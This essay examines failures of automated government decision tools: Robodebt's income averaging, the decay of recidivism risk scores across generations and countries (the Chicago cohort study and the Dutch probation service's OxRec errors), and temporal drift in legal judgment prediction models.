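Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held annual figures. As Community Legal Centres Australia explained in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Robodebt scheme used an automated system to look for inconsistencies between the two. To compare them, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

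Suppose a student works full time for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each, earning $26,000. She then leaves the job to study, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her income is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. On earnings of $1,000, she would lose $450 and be entitled to only $50. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate that she owed $5,850 in overpayments, although she was entitled to every dollar she received.

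Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount all year. But many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, as Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially likely to be assessed wrongly, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. Whiteford had warned about the method in 2017, and recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

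Averaging would have solved Danielle Johnson's problem. Her two wages spread over two periods come to £472 each, which is exactly what she earned. Whether a program should average depends on why the income is uneven. Johnson's was uneven only because of the banking calendar, while the student had no income for half the year. Neither program had a step to distinguish between these situations.

An official could have kept a false match from becoming a false debt by asking the employer for payslips before demanding money. Under Robodebt, the department instead asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy, and if she didn't answer or couldn't produce the evidence, it could rely on the average. This reversed the normal burden of proof, because the department was claiming the money but the recipient had to show that she didn't owe it. The claims went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year,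 and few people keep payslips from a casual job for that long.

The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It ended after the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt. The government then agreed to refund what it had collected, and in 2021 the court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation.

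The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and inconsistent with the law on calculating income. Its 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a phrase the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. SBS reported that Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up and recommended higher welfare payments instead. The victims' lawyers still went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

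### Was the software to blame?

A defender of automation can argue, largely correctly, that these were failures of policy and law that the computers only carried out. Dividing by 26 would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done it by hand. A clerk who followed the British regulations would also have counted Johnson's wages twice in June. Underhill said that the department's argument for simple, rigid rules would apply to a system run entirely on paper. The court's final order, which the Upper Tribunal quoted in 2023, declared the calculation method in the regulations unlawful, not the program. Meers, a legal scholar at York, gave the computer system a larger role in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, describing the double counting as an arbitrary consequence of the system's design.

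In Australia, people made the decisive choices. Officials proposed Robodebt, and a minister took it forward as a budget measure in 2015. In the preface printed in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" for determining entitlement, and remarked on how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal. Better code could not have fixed that. Making recipients disprove their debts was also a policy choice, and arguably did more harm than the averaging. Under the ordinary burden of proof, most of the false matches would have ended with a payslip and no debt.

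The software probably influenced the Robodebt policy as well as spreading it. Robodebt was attractive as a budget measure because a computer could produce debts without the cost of investigating each one. If the department had needed an official to collect payslips for every case, it would have pursued far fewer people, and the payslips would have shown that many of them owed nothing. The software made it affordable to skip this check, which would have caught mistakes.

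Speed mattered too, because one wrong assumption could affect thousands of people before the first of them had won a case. In a paper system, different clerks would have made different mistakes, and some would have noticed that a claimant with one steady job appeared to earn double in June and nothing in July. In Universal Credit, nobody routinely looked at the figures. But the regulations would not have let a clerk who noticed the problem move the wage to another month, so the clerk could only have told a superior. Two other cases give reason for caution about what officials will do. Robodebt continued for another two years after Whiteford's warning was available in 2017, and a Dutch government resigned in 2021 over the childcare benefits affair, according to a newspaper report cited in *The Automated State* (2024).

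Software also made the British rule harder to change once people knew it was wrong. A department can change what its clerks do by sending them a memo, but here officials argued for two years that changing the calculator would cost too much. But when a program makes the same mistake in every file and keeps proper records, the agency can find everyone affected and repay them, which would be close to impossible if a thousand clerks had applied the rule inconsistently. Correcting the program can also correct everyone's treatment at once.

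Although no drafter can list every exception in advance, as the last section argued, weekends and students with summer jobs were foreseeable. A tester would have found four months without a wage by running one salaried employee through the real paydays of 2018, and a debt that one student did not owe by entering her actual fortnightly earnings.

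## What happens when a prediction tool is used years after it was built?

Testing before launch is a weaker safeguard for a learned model than for an encoded rule. A risk score can pass every test at launch and be badly wrong ten years later, even though nobody has changed it, because people now differ from those in the records used to build it.

### Different people or different risks

Suppose a tool predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years, using only whether the defendant has a criminal record. In the records used to build the tool, police rearrested 50% of the people with a criminal record and 20% of those without one, so the tool uses those percentages as its predictions. If 100 defendants come to court and half of them have a criminal record, it predicts that 25 + 10 = 35 of them will be rearrested.

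Ten years later, 80 of the 100 defendants have a record. The tool now predicts 44 arrests, 40 among those with a record and 4 among those without, which will be right as long as the two groups' arrest rates are still 50% and 20%. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The mix of people has changed, which raises the average risk, but the formula still works because the risk for each type of person is the same.

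Now suppose that half the defendants have a record, as before, but the police have stopped arresting people for possessing cannabis, and the arrest rate for people with a record has fallen to 30%. There will be 15 + 10 = 25 arrests, but the tool still predicts 35. Statisticians call this kind of change in the relation between a trait and the outcome concept shift, or concept drift. The formula describes the old relation, so it is now wrong, no matter how many files were used to build it.

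A change in the mix of people can do harm. If the old files contained only five people over 60, the score for older people was little better than a guess, which matters once many of them come to court. The distinction also depends on what the tool records. Suppose steady jobs keep people out of trouble, but the tool doesn't record them. When a factory closes, the only change in the mix is that fewer people have steady jobs, but the traits the tool records now go with a higher risk than before.

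### Two generations in Chicago

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested whether models fitted to one generation still worked on the next. Their sample was 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago children that began in the mid-1990s. The older group were born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group were infants when the study began. Interviewers had recorded the same traits at about the same ages in both groups, and the researchers added Illinois arrest records up to 2020. The models predicted whether police would arrest a person between the ages of 17 and 24.

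The researchers fitted four types of model to the older group. Logistic regression gives each trait a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. Lasso and ridge regression do the same but shrink the weights, so that the model picks up less noise. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees. Each type used either six classic risk factors (sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation) or a full set of 35, which added items such as aggression, family size and violent crime in the neighbourhood. These are the results for two of the eight combinations:

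| | Logistic regression, 6 factors | Lasso, 35 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction, younger group | 89% | 56% |
| AUC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |

The calibration slope is the slope of a straight line through zero that relates predicted risk to actual arrests, and a slope of 1 is perfect. Both models came close to 1 on the generation they had learned from. On the younger generation, the six-factor model's slope was 0.53, so a person with a predicted risk of 40% had an actual risk of about 21% (0.53 × 40). The prediction was 89% too high, as the table shows. A judge who detained everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would detain this person, whose actual risk was well below that threshold. Ridge regression and random forests gave similar results,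 so choosing a different algorithm would not have avoided the problem.

As in the earlier example of a tool used in a second city, the AUC barely reflected the errors. The 35-factor model overpredicted arrests by more than half, but its AUC fell only from 0.730 to 0.712 because it still ranked people almost as well as before.

Many tools report only a band such as "high risk". Montana and colleagues argue that ranking people by risk is not enough for a court, because a tool can correctly pick out the riskiest people in a group even when none of them poses a high risk. They compare this with medicine, where doctors decide about life support based on a patient's own chance of survival, not on how it compares with other patients'.

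The ranking had changed too. The researchers listed the quarter of the younger group with the highest scores, first using a model trained on the older group and then using one trained on the younger group. On average the two lists shared 53% of their members, ranging from 44% to 64% across the eight combinations. Two unrelated lists would have shared about 25%. When different types of model were applied to the older group, their lists overlapped by 65% to 98%, so the researchers attributed the disagreement to the change of generation.

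The overlap figure is less reliable than the slopes. Two models fitted to separate small samples will disagree somewhat by chance, even if nothing has changed between the samples. Comparing several methods on one sample doesn't show how large that chance disagreement is.

### Lowering every score

Arrests had become rarer overall, so the simplest repair would be to lower every score by the same amount. In the cannabis example, subtracting ten percentage points from both scores gives 40% and 10%. The predicted total is then 20 + 5 = 25, which is correct. But the true rates are 30% and 20%, so the tool still overstates the risk of people with a record and now understates everyone else's. A uniform reduction also does not change the ranking.

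The Chicago data had the same problem. The researchers fitted the six-factor logistic regression to each generation separately and compared the weights. A positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it. Some of the weights were:

| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | −0.77 | −1.70 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 |
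| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Caregiver a first-generation immigrant | −0.50 | 0.45 |

A uniform reduction could correct for the lower starting level, and the weights for sex and self-control hardly changed. But having an immigrant caregiver was associated with lower risk in the older generation and higher risk in the younger one, and having a single caregiver mattered much more in the younger generation. Chance probably doesn't explain either change, though it might explain the change in the weight for poverty. Which weights shift depends on which traits the model includes, so the change in a single weight is not a sound basis for a theory of crime.

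More refined corrections didn't remove the bias either. The researchers added whether the police had arrested a person at 17 or 18, and predicted arrests from ages 19 to 24. That helped, but the slopes were still only 0.60 and 0.74. The bias also remained when they looked only at people with very low self-control, left out drug arrests, or added census figures for the neighbourhood at three different ages.

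This problem is separate from racial bias. A tool is racially biased if, for example, it overstates the risk of Black defendants but not that of white defendants who come to court in the same year. In Chicago, the six-factor model was well calibrated for each racial group in the older generation, with slopes of 0.95 to 1, but overpredicted for every group in the younger generation, with slopes of 0.45 to 0.60. It was therefore unfair to younger people compared with people of the same race born a decade or so earlier. An audit that only compares racial groups could approve a tool that exaggerates everyone's risk. An earlier study of Chicago arrests, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), also found no significant interaction between generation and race or gender. The inflated scores could still widen racial inequality, because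 they can lead to refused bail and longer sentences, which can bring people into further contact with the justice system.

### Seventeen years without an update

Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist who co-wrote the 2023 study, reports in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026) that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder by almost 100%. By the age of 20, people born in the mid-1990s had about half the arrest rate of people born in the early to mid-1980s. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of their data in which changes in behaviour and changes in enforcement contributed about equally to the decline. A model that predicts arrests will go out of date when either behaviour or enforcement changes.

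The 89% figure comes from models that the researchers built themselves and tested on a cross-section of young Chicagoans rather than on defendants, so it doesn't measure the error of any tool that courts use. Those tools usually predict less than seven years ahead and rely more on criminal history. The researchers' models overstated the risk because arrests were falling. A tool fitted when crime was low and used during a crime wave would probably understate it. Some of the American trends have since levelled off or reversed.

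Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) published a comment on the study. In a 2021 paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan had described the human alternative to such tools, a criminal justice system that makes inconsistent judgments and mistaken predictions, and in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently. So it isn't enough to show that an old tool is inaccurate, because the judge who would decide without it may be worse.

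Montana and colleagues accept this, and say that judges may have the same bias. A judge who started work during the murders of the early 1990s may still have those defendants in mind. But a judge, unlike a formula, can notice that the courtroom has become quieter. The researchers leave it to later research to determine how well police officers and judges update their beliefs when society changes.

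Agencies often go longer without updating their tools than the gap between the two Chicago generations. From 2003 until 2020, New York City's Criminal Justice Agency used the same tool, without updating it, to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court. Montana and colleagues say that gaps of ten or even more than 15 years between updates are common. Sampson suspects that the models are even more outdated in departments with less money.

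More frequent updates would help, but the data they need arrive late. To find out whether the police arrest somebody between the ages of 17 and 24, a researcher has to wait until that person turns 25. A model fitted in 2026 therefore can't use complete records for anyone who turned 17 after 2018. The delay is only two years for a tool that predicts two years ahead, which is a good reason to prefer short predictions. An engineer can also give recent files more weight than old ones, but the predictions then depend mostly on fewer files, and Montana and colleagues say the method would need testing.

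Sampson argues that updating cannot solve the problem alone, because a new model is fitted to a relation that is still changing. He wants researchers to study how the common risk factors change from one generation to the next and to build those changes into the models. The proposal is attractive in principle, but it requires forecasting social change, and few people in 1990 predicted the fall in crime that followed.

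An individual's score can go out of date even when the tool is new. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, a study of people serving sentences outside prison, reports that models became significantly inaccurate over time if they ignored how long a person had gone without offending. A probation office that keeps using the score from the day of sentencing ignores this information, whichever tool it uses.

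### When the law changes

Some machine-learning models predict the decisions of courts instead of the behaviour of defendants. Lawyers can use them to decide whether to sue or settle. Society changes gradually, but a legislature or a supreme court can change the correct answer to a legal question overnight.

When most American courts rejected *Riggs v. Palmer*, a model fitted to their judgments would have predicted that an heir who murdered the deceased would still inherit, and it would usually have been right. The facts of such cases are much the same today, but courts now decide them differently, which makes this a clear example of concept shift.

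Suppose a model has learned from 5,000 judgments that all went the same way. The supreme court overrules them, and a year later there are 50 new judgments that go the other way on the same facts. If an engineer refits the model to all 5,050 judgments, it will give the new outcome a probability of about 1%. Any law student who had read the overruling judgment would have predicted all 50 outcomes correctly. Ordinary fitting counts every case equally, whereas lawyers know that one decision of the highest court outweighs thousands of older ones.

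The engineer could throw away the old judgments, but most of them probably concern points of law that have not changed. The engineer could instead give the model the date of each case. *PILOT* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a small network that turns the date into a correction and adds it to the original prediction. Since the correction depends only on the date, it moves the score for a given outcome by the same amount in every case from that date. That suits a court that has become stricter in general. Like lowering every risk score equally, it works poorly after an overruling, which reverses the answer in some cases and leaves the rest unchanged.

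None of this allows a model to foresee an overruling, because the old judgments contain no examples of the new outcome. Lawyers can sometimes predict one when new judges join a court or recent opinions criticise a precedent. A model given the same clues might too, but it would have to learn what they mean from the few past overrulings, most of which concerned other questions.

### Testing on later cases

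The way engineers test these models can hide the problem. If they shuffle twenty years of judgments and set aside a random tenth for testing, the model will have been trained on cases decided in the same months as the test cases. In real use, it has to predict next year's cases from those of earlier years.

In 2020, Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling of the University of Groningen reported that their models predicted with an average accuracy of 75% whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when the models had to predict later cases from earlier ones.

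The largest recent test, *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026), used about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, after Russia annexed Crimea; and 2022–2026, since the full-scale invasion. Ovcharov trained four versions of XLM-RoBERTa, an older kind of language model suited to sorting texts rather than writing them. Each model took the court's statement of the facts as input and predicted whether the court had granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. The models were scored by macro-F1, which averages how reliably a model identifies each of the three outcomes and has a maximum of 100.

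The larger general-purpose model, trained on pre-war cases, scored 68.2 on other pre-war cases, 54.1 on cases from the middle period and 41.0 on those from 2022–2026, a loss of 27.2 points. The smaller model lost 20.3 points. Two versions with extra training on legal texts lost only 11 to 12 points, but they had scored much lower on the pre-war cases.

Part of this loss arose because the newest cases were harder for every model. Even the large model trained on the 2022–2026 period scored only 59.1 on them, while the pre-war model scored 41.0. The difference of 18.1 points is a fairer measure of how much was lost by training on old judgments, and the other 9.1 points reflect the harder cases. For the smaller model, the corresponding figures are 13.4 and 6.9 points.

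The general-purpose models showed no loss in the other direction, when they were trained on later cases and tested on earlier ones. The large model, trained on cases from 2022–2026, scored 68.6 on pre-war cases, better than on its own period. Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is additive, since legislatures add new statutes and seldom abolish old ones entirely, so a recent judgment still contains much of the old law. That may be part of the reason, but both general-purpose models did best on pre-war cases whichever period they were trained on, which suggests that those cases were easier. The mix of outcomes also differed, with fewer dismissals in the pre-war set and equal numbers of each outcome in the two later sets.

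The experiment also can't separate a change in the cases from a change in the law. Performance fell most on dismissals, which Ovcharov attributes to new grounds for dismissal under martial law. That would be a change in the law, but the invasion must also have brought kinds of disputes that hardly existed in 2013. Ovcharov also mentions new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, but these can't explain much of the drop in a set of civil and commercial cases.

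Retraining worked fairly well. When Ovcharov trained the large model on the three periods in date order, its score on the newest cases rose from 41.6 to 60.6, and its score on the pre-war cases did not fall. When the order was reversed, its score on the newest cases fell from 62.1 to 49.9. The first result is based on two training runs and the second on one. The results also call for some caution because the models' scores on cases from the periods they were trained on differ by up to three points between two of the paper's tables.

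The four language models were not strong predictors even at the start. A much simpler method based on word counts scored 86.5 on pre-war cases and 69.3 on the newest, well ahead of all four. Ovcharov thinks it did better partly because it used the full text and could pick up phrases that reveal the outcome. In an earlier study by Ovcharov, word-count models also lost 27.9 points between the first period and the last, so the decline affects more than one type of model. Current language models may behave differently, because a lawyer can give them the new statute or the overruling judgment to read along with the case, which was never possible with a fitted classifier.

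Ukraine is also close to a worst case, since Ovcharov drew the boundaries between periods at a war and an invasion. *ChronosLex* (2024), a paper on classifying legal texts over time, warns that a single cut-off date can mislead, because an unusual event may fall on one side of it. It recommends a rolling test, which trains the model on everything up to a given year, tests it on the next year, then moves forward and repeats. In Ukraine, this would show whether performance declined by a point or two each year or fell sharply in 2022. Annual retraining could keep up with a gradual decline, but after a sudden change in the law somebody would have to stop using the model until there were enough new judgments to retrain it.

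## What happens when a prediction tool is moved to another country or culture?

A risk score can be wrong from its first day in a new country because the people are different, the same traits may indicate a different level of risk, and officials may define the terms of the same question differently. The Chicago researchers, by contrast, compared two generations who grew up in one city, and interviewers had recorded the same traits for both.

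The Dutch probation service ran into all three problems with OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The service's three organisations write reports advising prosecutors and judges, for example on whether a sentence should include treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. They adopted OxRec in 2018, made it compulsory in every such report, and used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026 the inspectorate that supervises the Dutch justice system concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") that the service had never applied the tool correctly (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026).

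### Thirteen questions

A probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about the person. Three cover sex, age and marital status, and four cover education, work, income and a neighbourhood score. Another three cover how long the person has been in detention, whether the current offence was violent and any earlier conviction for violence. The last three cover alcohol misuse, drug misuse and psychological problems.

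OxRec then gives the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two, with separate figures for violent offences. It also labels the risk low, medium or high. Medium starts at 30% and high at 50% for reoffending of any kind, compared with 10% and 30% for violent reoffending.

Researchers at Oxford University published the formula in 2016. They had fitted it to the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, using Cox regression, a method for events that may happen sooner, later or never. Each answer adds to a total or subtracts from it, and a model of this type turns the total into a probability as follows:

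```
risk = 1 − S^(e^total)
```

Here S is the probability that a person with a total of zero does not reoffend in the period, and e is about 2.718. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to the total and being a woman subtracts 1.364. Suppose a man with a total of zero has a 10% risk, so that S is 0.9. A second man who differed only in misusing drugs would have an exponent of 1.51 and a risk of 1 − 0.9<sup>1.51</sup>, or 14.7%. A woman with the same answers as the first man would have an exponent of 0.26 and a risk of 2.7%.

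The formula's weights are based on what Swedish prisoners did after their release. The Dutch service used them for prisoners, for convicted people who had never been to prison, and for suspects awaiting trial. Some of those suspects are innocent and so have no first offence to repeat, but the formula does not account for this.

### From Sweden to the Netherlands

Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the tool's developers to test it on Dutch records. They used records from 2011 and 2012 for 15,401 people. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, which is a drop from "reasonable" to "limited" on the Inspectorate's scale.

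The formula also overestimated Dutch reoffending by a wide margin. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, yet fewer of them reoffended. Drug misuse raises the score, so the difference in drug use alone would have led to more reoffending in the Dutch group. Something else must have lowered it. Many of the Dutch group had never been in prison, which may be one reason, and differences in policing may be another.

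The developers corrected the overestimate by multiplying everyone's prediction by the same factor, so that the average matched the Dutch figures. Like lowering every score in Chicago, this corrects the average but leaves the ranking and the weights unchanged. If drug misuse matters less in Rotterdam than it did in Swedish prisons, the formula still gives it the Swedish weight.

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputes that the tool relies on old Swedish data. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Fazel says the developers adapted the model for the Dutch population and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. The adaptation changed the overall level of the predictions, but the relative weights of the answers still come from the Swedish data, and those weights are what distinguish one defendant from another.

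The definitions also changed for 11 of the 13 questions. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also count voluntary work and looking after one's own children as employment. A father who stays at home with his children gets the weight estimated from Swedes with paid work, although the Swedish data can't be used to test whether caring for children protects against reoffending as well as a job does. The developers wrote that the new definitions may have contributed to the weaker Dutch result.

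Retraining would have dealt with much of this, because it recalculates every weight using local records and definitions. According to the Inspectorate, the service could have retrained OxRec on the records used for the Dutch test, or later on the data it had collected since 2018, but it did neither.

### Two missing questions

The original formula had 15 inputs. The Dutch version leaves out migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis.

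The service dropped migration background because scoring people by ethnic origin would violate the first article of the Dutch constitution. But the formula still required a value, so everyone received 30.75% of the weight, because 30.75% of the prisoners in the Swedish data had a migration background. The table shows the effect with an invented weight of 0.400.

| | Original formula | Dutch version | Difference |
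|---|---|---|---|
| Migration background | 0.400 | 0.123 | −0.277 |
| No migration background | 0 | 0.123 | +0.123 |

In the Swedish prisons these differences would cancel out, since 30.75% of −0.277 and 69.25% of +0.123 add up to zero. The method is therefore acceptable for estimating the average risk of a population, but only if the proportion of people with a migration background is the same as in the Swedish prisons. If half the group had a migration background, the average total would be 0.077 too low. Each person either has a migration background or does not, so the Dutch version misstates every individual's total compared with the original formula.

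Going back to the original weights would be unlawful, so the remedy is to refit the formula without the question. This would change all the other weights, because the fitting procedure sets them jointly. The drawback is that if people with a migration background tend to live in certain neighbourhoods or have lower incomes, the new weights for neighbourhood and income will include part of the missing question's effect.

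The use of neighbourhood and income was already in dispute. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The minister replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status, and the probation service argued that it changed the probabilities by only 0–2% on average. The Inspectorate used that figure against the service. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, which an agency may use only under strict conditions, including that they make the tool substantially more accurate. A question that barely changes the result is unlikely to meet that condition. Nobody has measured the effect of removing income.

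The developers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the Dutch formula treats everyone as not having it. An officer with a psychiatrist's report of psychosis can answer the general question about psychological problems but has nowhere to enter the diagnosis. Severe mental illness raises the risk score in the original formula, so the Dutch version scores people who have it too low.

### Swapped formulas

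The service also made three programming errors, which would have done damage even if OxRec had been developed on Dutch data. The Dutch version has one formula for prisoners and another for people who are not in prison. The software swapped them, so it underestimated prisoners' risks and overestimated other people's.

The software also classed anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as a non-prisoner. By luck, this did no further harm, because the swap gave non-prisoners the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for these people. Repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong one.

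Finally, the software used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse when predicting general reoffending, while the published formula has 0.571. For someone whose risk would be 30% without drug misuse, the software's weight gives 44.9% instead of the correct 46.8%.

All three errors had been in the software since 2018. The correct formula was public, so a programmer could have found the errors by calculating results for a few invented people by hand and comparing them with the software's output. This kind of test cannot detect distribution shift, because a program can reproduce the published formula perfectly and still make wrong predictions about Dutch people.

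### What the 21% measures

To estimate the damage, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated each risk twice, once with the developers' formula and once the way the service's software did, and compared the labels.

| Label from the service's software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
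| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The appendix on method in the Inspectorate's report shows that its simulation combined the programming errors with the two missing questions. The resulting figure, that 21% of general risk labels were wrong, therefore includes a consequence of moving the tool as well as mistakes in installing it. The government's response to parliament, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), attributes the whole 21% to faults in the software, and the summary of the Inspectorate's report invites the same reading. The swap of the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners probably accounts for a large part of the figure. The Inspectorate explains that the effect on violent reoffending was smaller because the two formulas differ less there.

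The figure leaves out most of the damage from distribution shift. Both calculations used the Swedish weights with the Dutch adjustment, so the simulation could not show whether those weights suit Dutch people or what effect the new definitions had. The fall in the AUC is better evidence on both questions, although it can't separate the effect of the change of country from that of the change of definitions.

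The 21% is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of real people, and each combination counts once, however rare it is. The simulation must have varied severe mental illness like any other answer to measure the effect of leaving it out, so about half the combinations would include it. Fazel puts the actual rate at no more than 3% in comparable groups.

Fazel told NL Times that the Inspectorate had overstated the problem and that the original developers had no part in the faulty software. Using simulated data for 100,000 people, the developers found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. The Inspectorate's results are closer to this than they look. For violent reoffending, it also found average errors of about one percentage point. For general reoffending, 75% of the combinations came out too low, by 4.9 points on average, and the overestimates averaged 6.2 points.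 If the remaining quarter were all overestimates, they would offset part of the underestimates, leaving a net underestimate of about two points.

Errors that cancel out across a population still affect individual defendants, though. Somebody whose risk should have been 53% but was calculated as 48% went to court labelled "medium" instead of "high". Neither simulation shows how often this happened. The service could presumably find out, at least for the three programming errors, by running its stored answers through the correct formula.

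### The officer's own judgment

The service argued in its defence that officers make the decisions and OxRec only gives them something to check their judgment against. It had a reasonable motive for wanting such a check, because officers often never hear whether the people they assessed reoffended and so have little chance to learn from their mistakes. The service also cites research in which professional judgment combined with a tool did better than professional judgment alone.

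*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes a stronger role for the score. Officers could depart from it only if they gave reasons. The software showed them the result immediately before they entered their own final judgment, which can pull that judgment towards the score. Officers heard in a training podcast that their own assessment was as reliable as a coin toss. The podcast also suggested that an officer who thought the risk was medium when OxRec returned "low" could check whether the score was only a point or two below the boundary and adjust their professional judgment accordingly.

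In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgments agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases. This doesn't establish that officers deferred to the tool, because an officer and a formula looking at the same criminal record will often agree independently. The Inspectorate's interviews with officers are more informative, though it interviewed only five. Some said they gave the score as much weight as their own estimate, that it saved them thinking and explaining, and that it could decide doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could certainly depart from the score. Cynthia Liem of Delft University told a Dutch news programme that algorithms "make it very attractive not to think", according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

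When a tool is moved to another country, officers' lack of information about it matters more than their general willingness to defer to it. The officers using OxRec did not see its weights, and the Inspectorate found that nobody had explained the tool well enough for them to recognise the people for whom it was unreliable. An officer who knew that the formula ignored psychosis could have corrected for it, but one who had heard only that the tool was dependable would have had good reason to trust a low score.

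### The pause

The Inspectorate warned the three organisations in July 2025. They repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in the seven months after the warning. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of written answers to parliament, State Secretary Van Bruggen wrote that officers first needed new working arrangements and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible.

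During the pause, officers assess the risk of reoffending with the service's structured questionnaire and safeguards such as a check by a colleague. The Ministry of Justice and Security wants to resume using OxRec once the improvements are complete, because it considers the tool good for efficiency and consistency. The service has promised to verify the whole program first. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, listed the tool as "in development" after the pause began and stated that the Dutch validation was being repeated. Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

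Another member of parliament asked whether anyone had demonstrably received too heavy a punishment because of an algorithm. The government answered no in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), but it also maintains that nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have advised with a correct score, so it has no way of identifying such a case. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec result, but did not investigate how much weight the courts gave it.

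### Tools for sexual offences

For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, Dutch officers also use three points-based tools. STATIC-99R scores ten fixed facts, such as age and previous convictions. STABLE-2007 covers factors that can change slowly, such as loneliness and impulsiveness, and ACUTE-2007 covers those that can change quickly, such as access to potential victims. North American researchers developed all three, and the data behind STATIC-99R go back to 1957.

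The Inspectorate found no programming errors in these tools, but it found little evidence that they work in the Netherlands. Researchers had tested only one of the three, STATIC-99R, on Dutch offenders, using records from 1995 to 2002. Its AUC was a reasonable 0.74, but they did not examine calibration, so nobody knows whether Dutch offenders in the "high" category reoffend as often as the label implies.

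The labels are also easy to misread. A risk is labelled high from 19.6% in STATIC-99R, but from 30% for violence and 50% for offences in general in OxRec. Officers see no percentage for the sexual-offence tools. The manuals also require a combined score when an officer uses more than one of the tools, but the software does not calculate it. Officers' judgments agreed with these tools in 82.1% of cases. The ministry did not think the findings required a pause.

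### Ewert v. Canada

STATIC-99R differs from an older tool, STATIC-99, only in the points it gives for age. STATIC-99 was one of five tools at issue in *Ewert v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2018. The case concerned their use within Canada, where the prison service was applying them to Indigenous prisoners although researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people.

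Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons under two life sentences. Besides STATIC-99, he challenged a checklist for psychopathy (the PCL-R), two guides that estimate the risk of violence (VRAG and SORAG) and a scale for sexual offenders (VRS-SO). Scores from these tools can affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole.

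One item in STATIC-99R shows how culture could distort a score. A man gets a point if he has never lived with a partner for at least two years. In the group used to develop the tool, such men may often have had trouble forming relationships, and that trouble may have been associated with reoffending. In a community where young men usually stay with their parents or travel for work, the same answer may not indicate such trouble, but it still adds a point.

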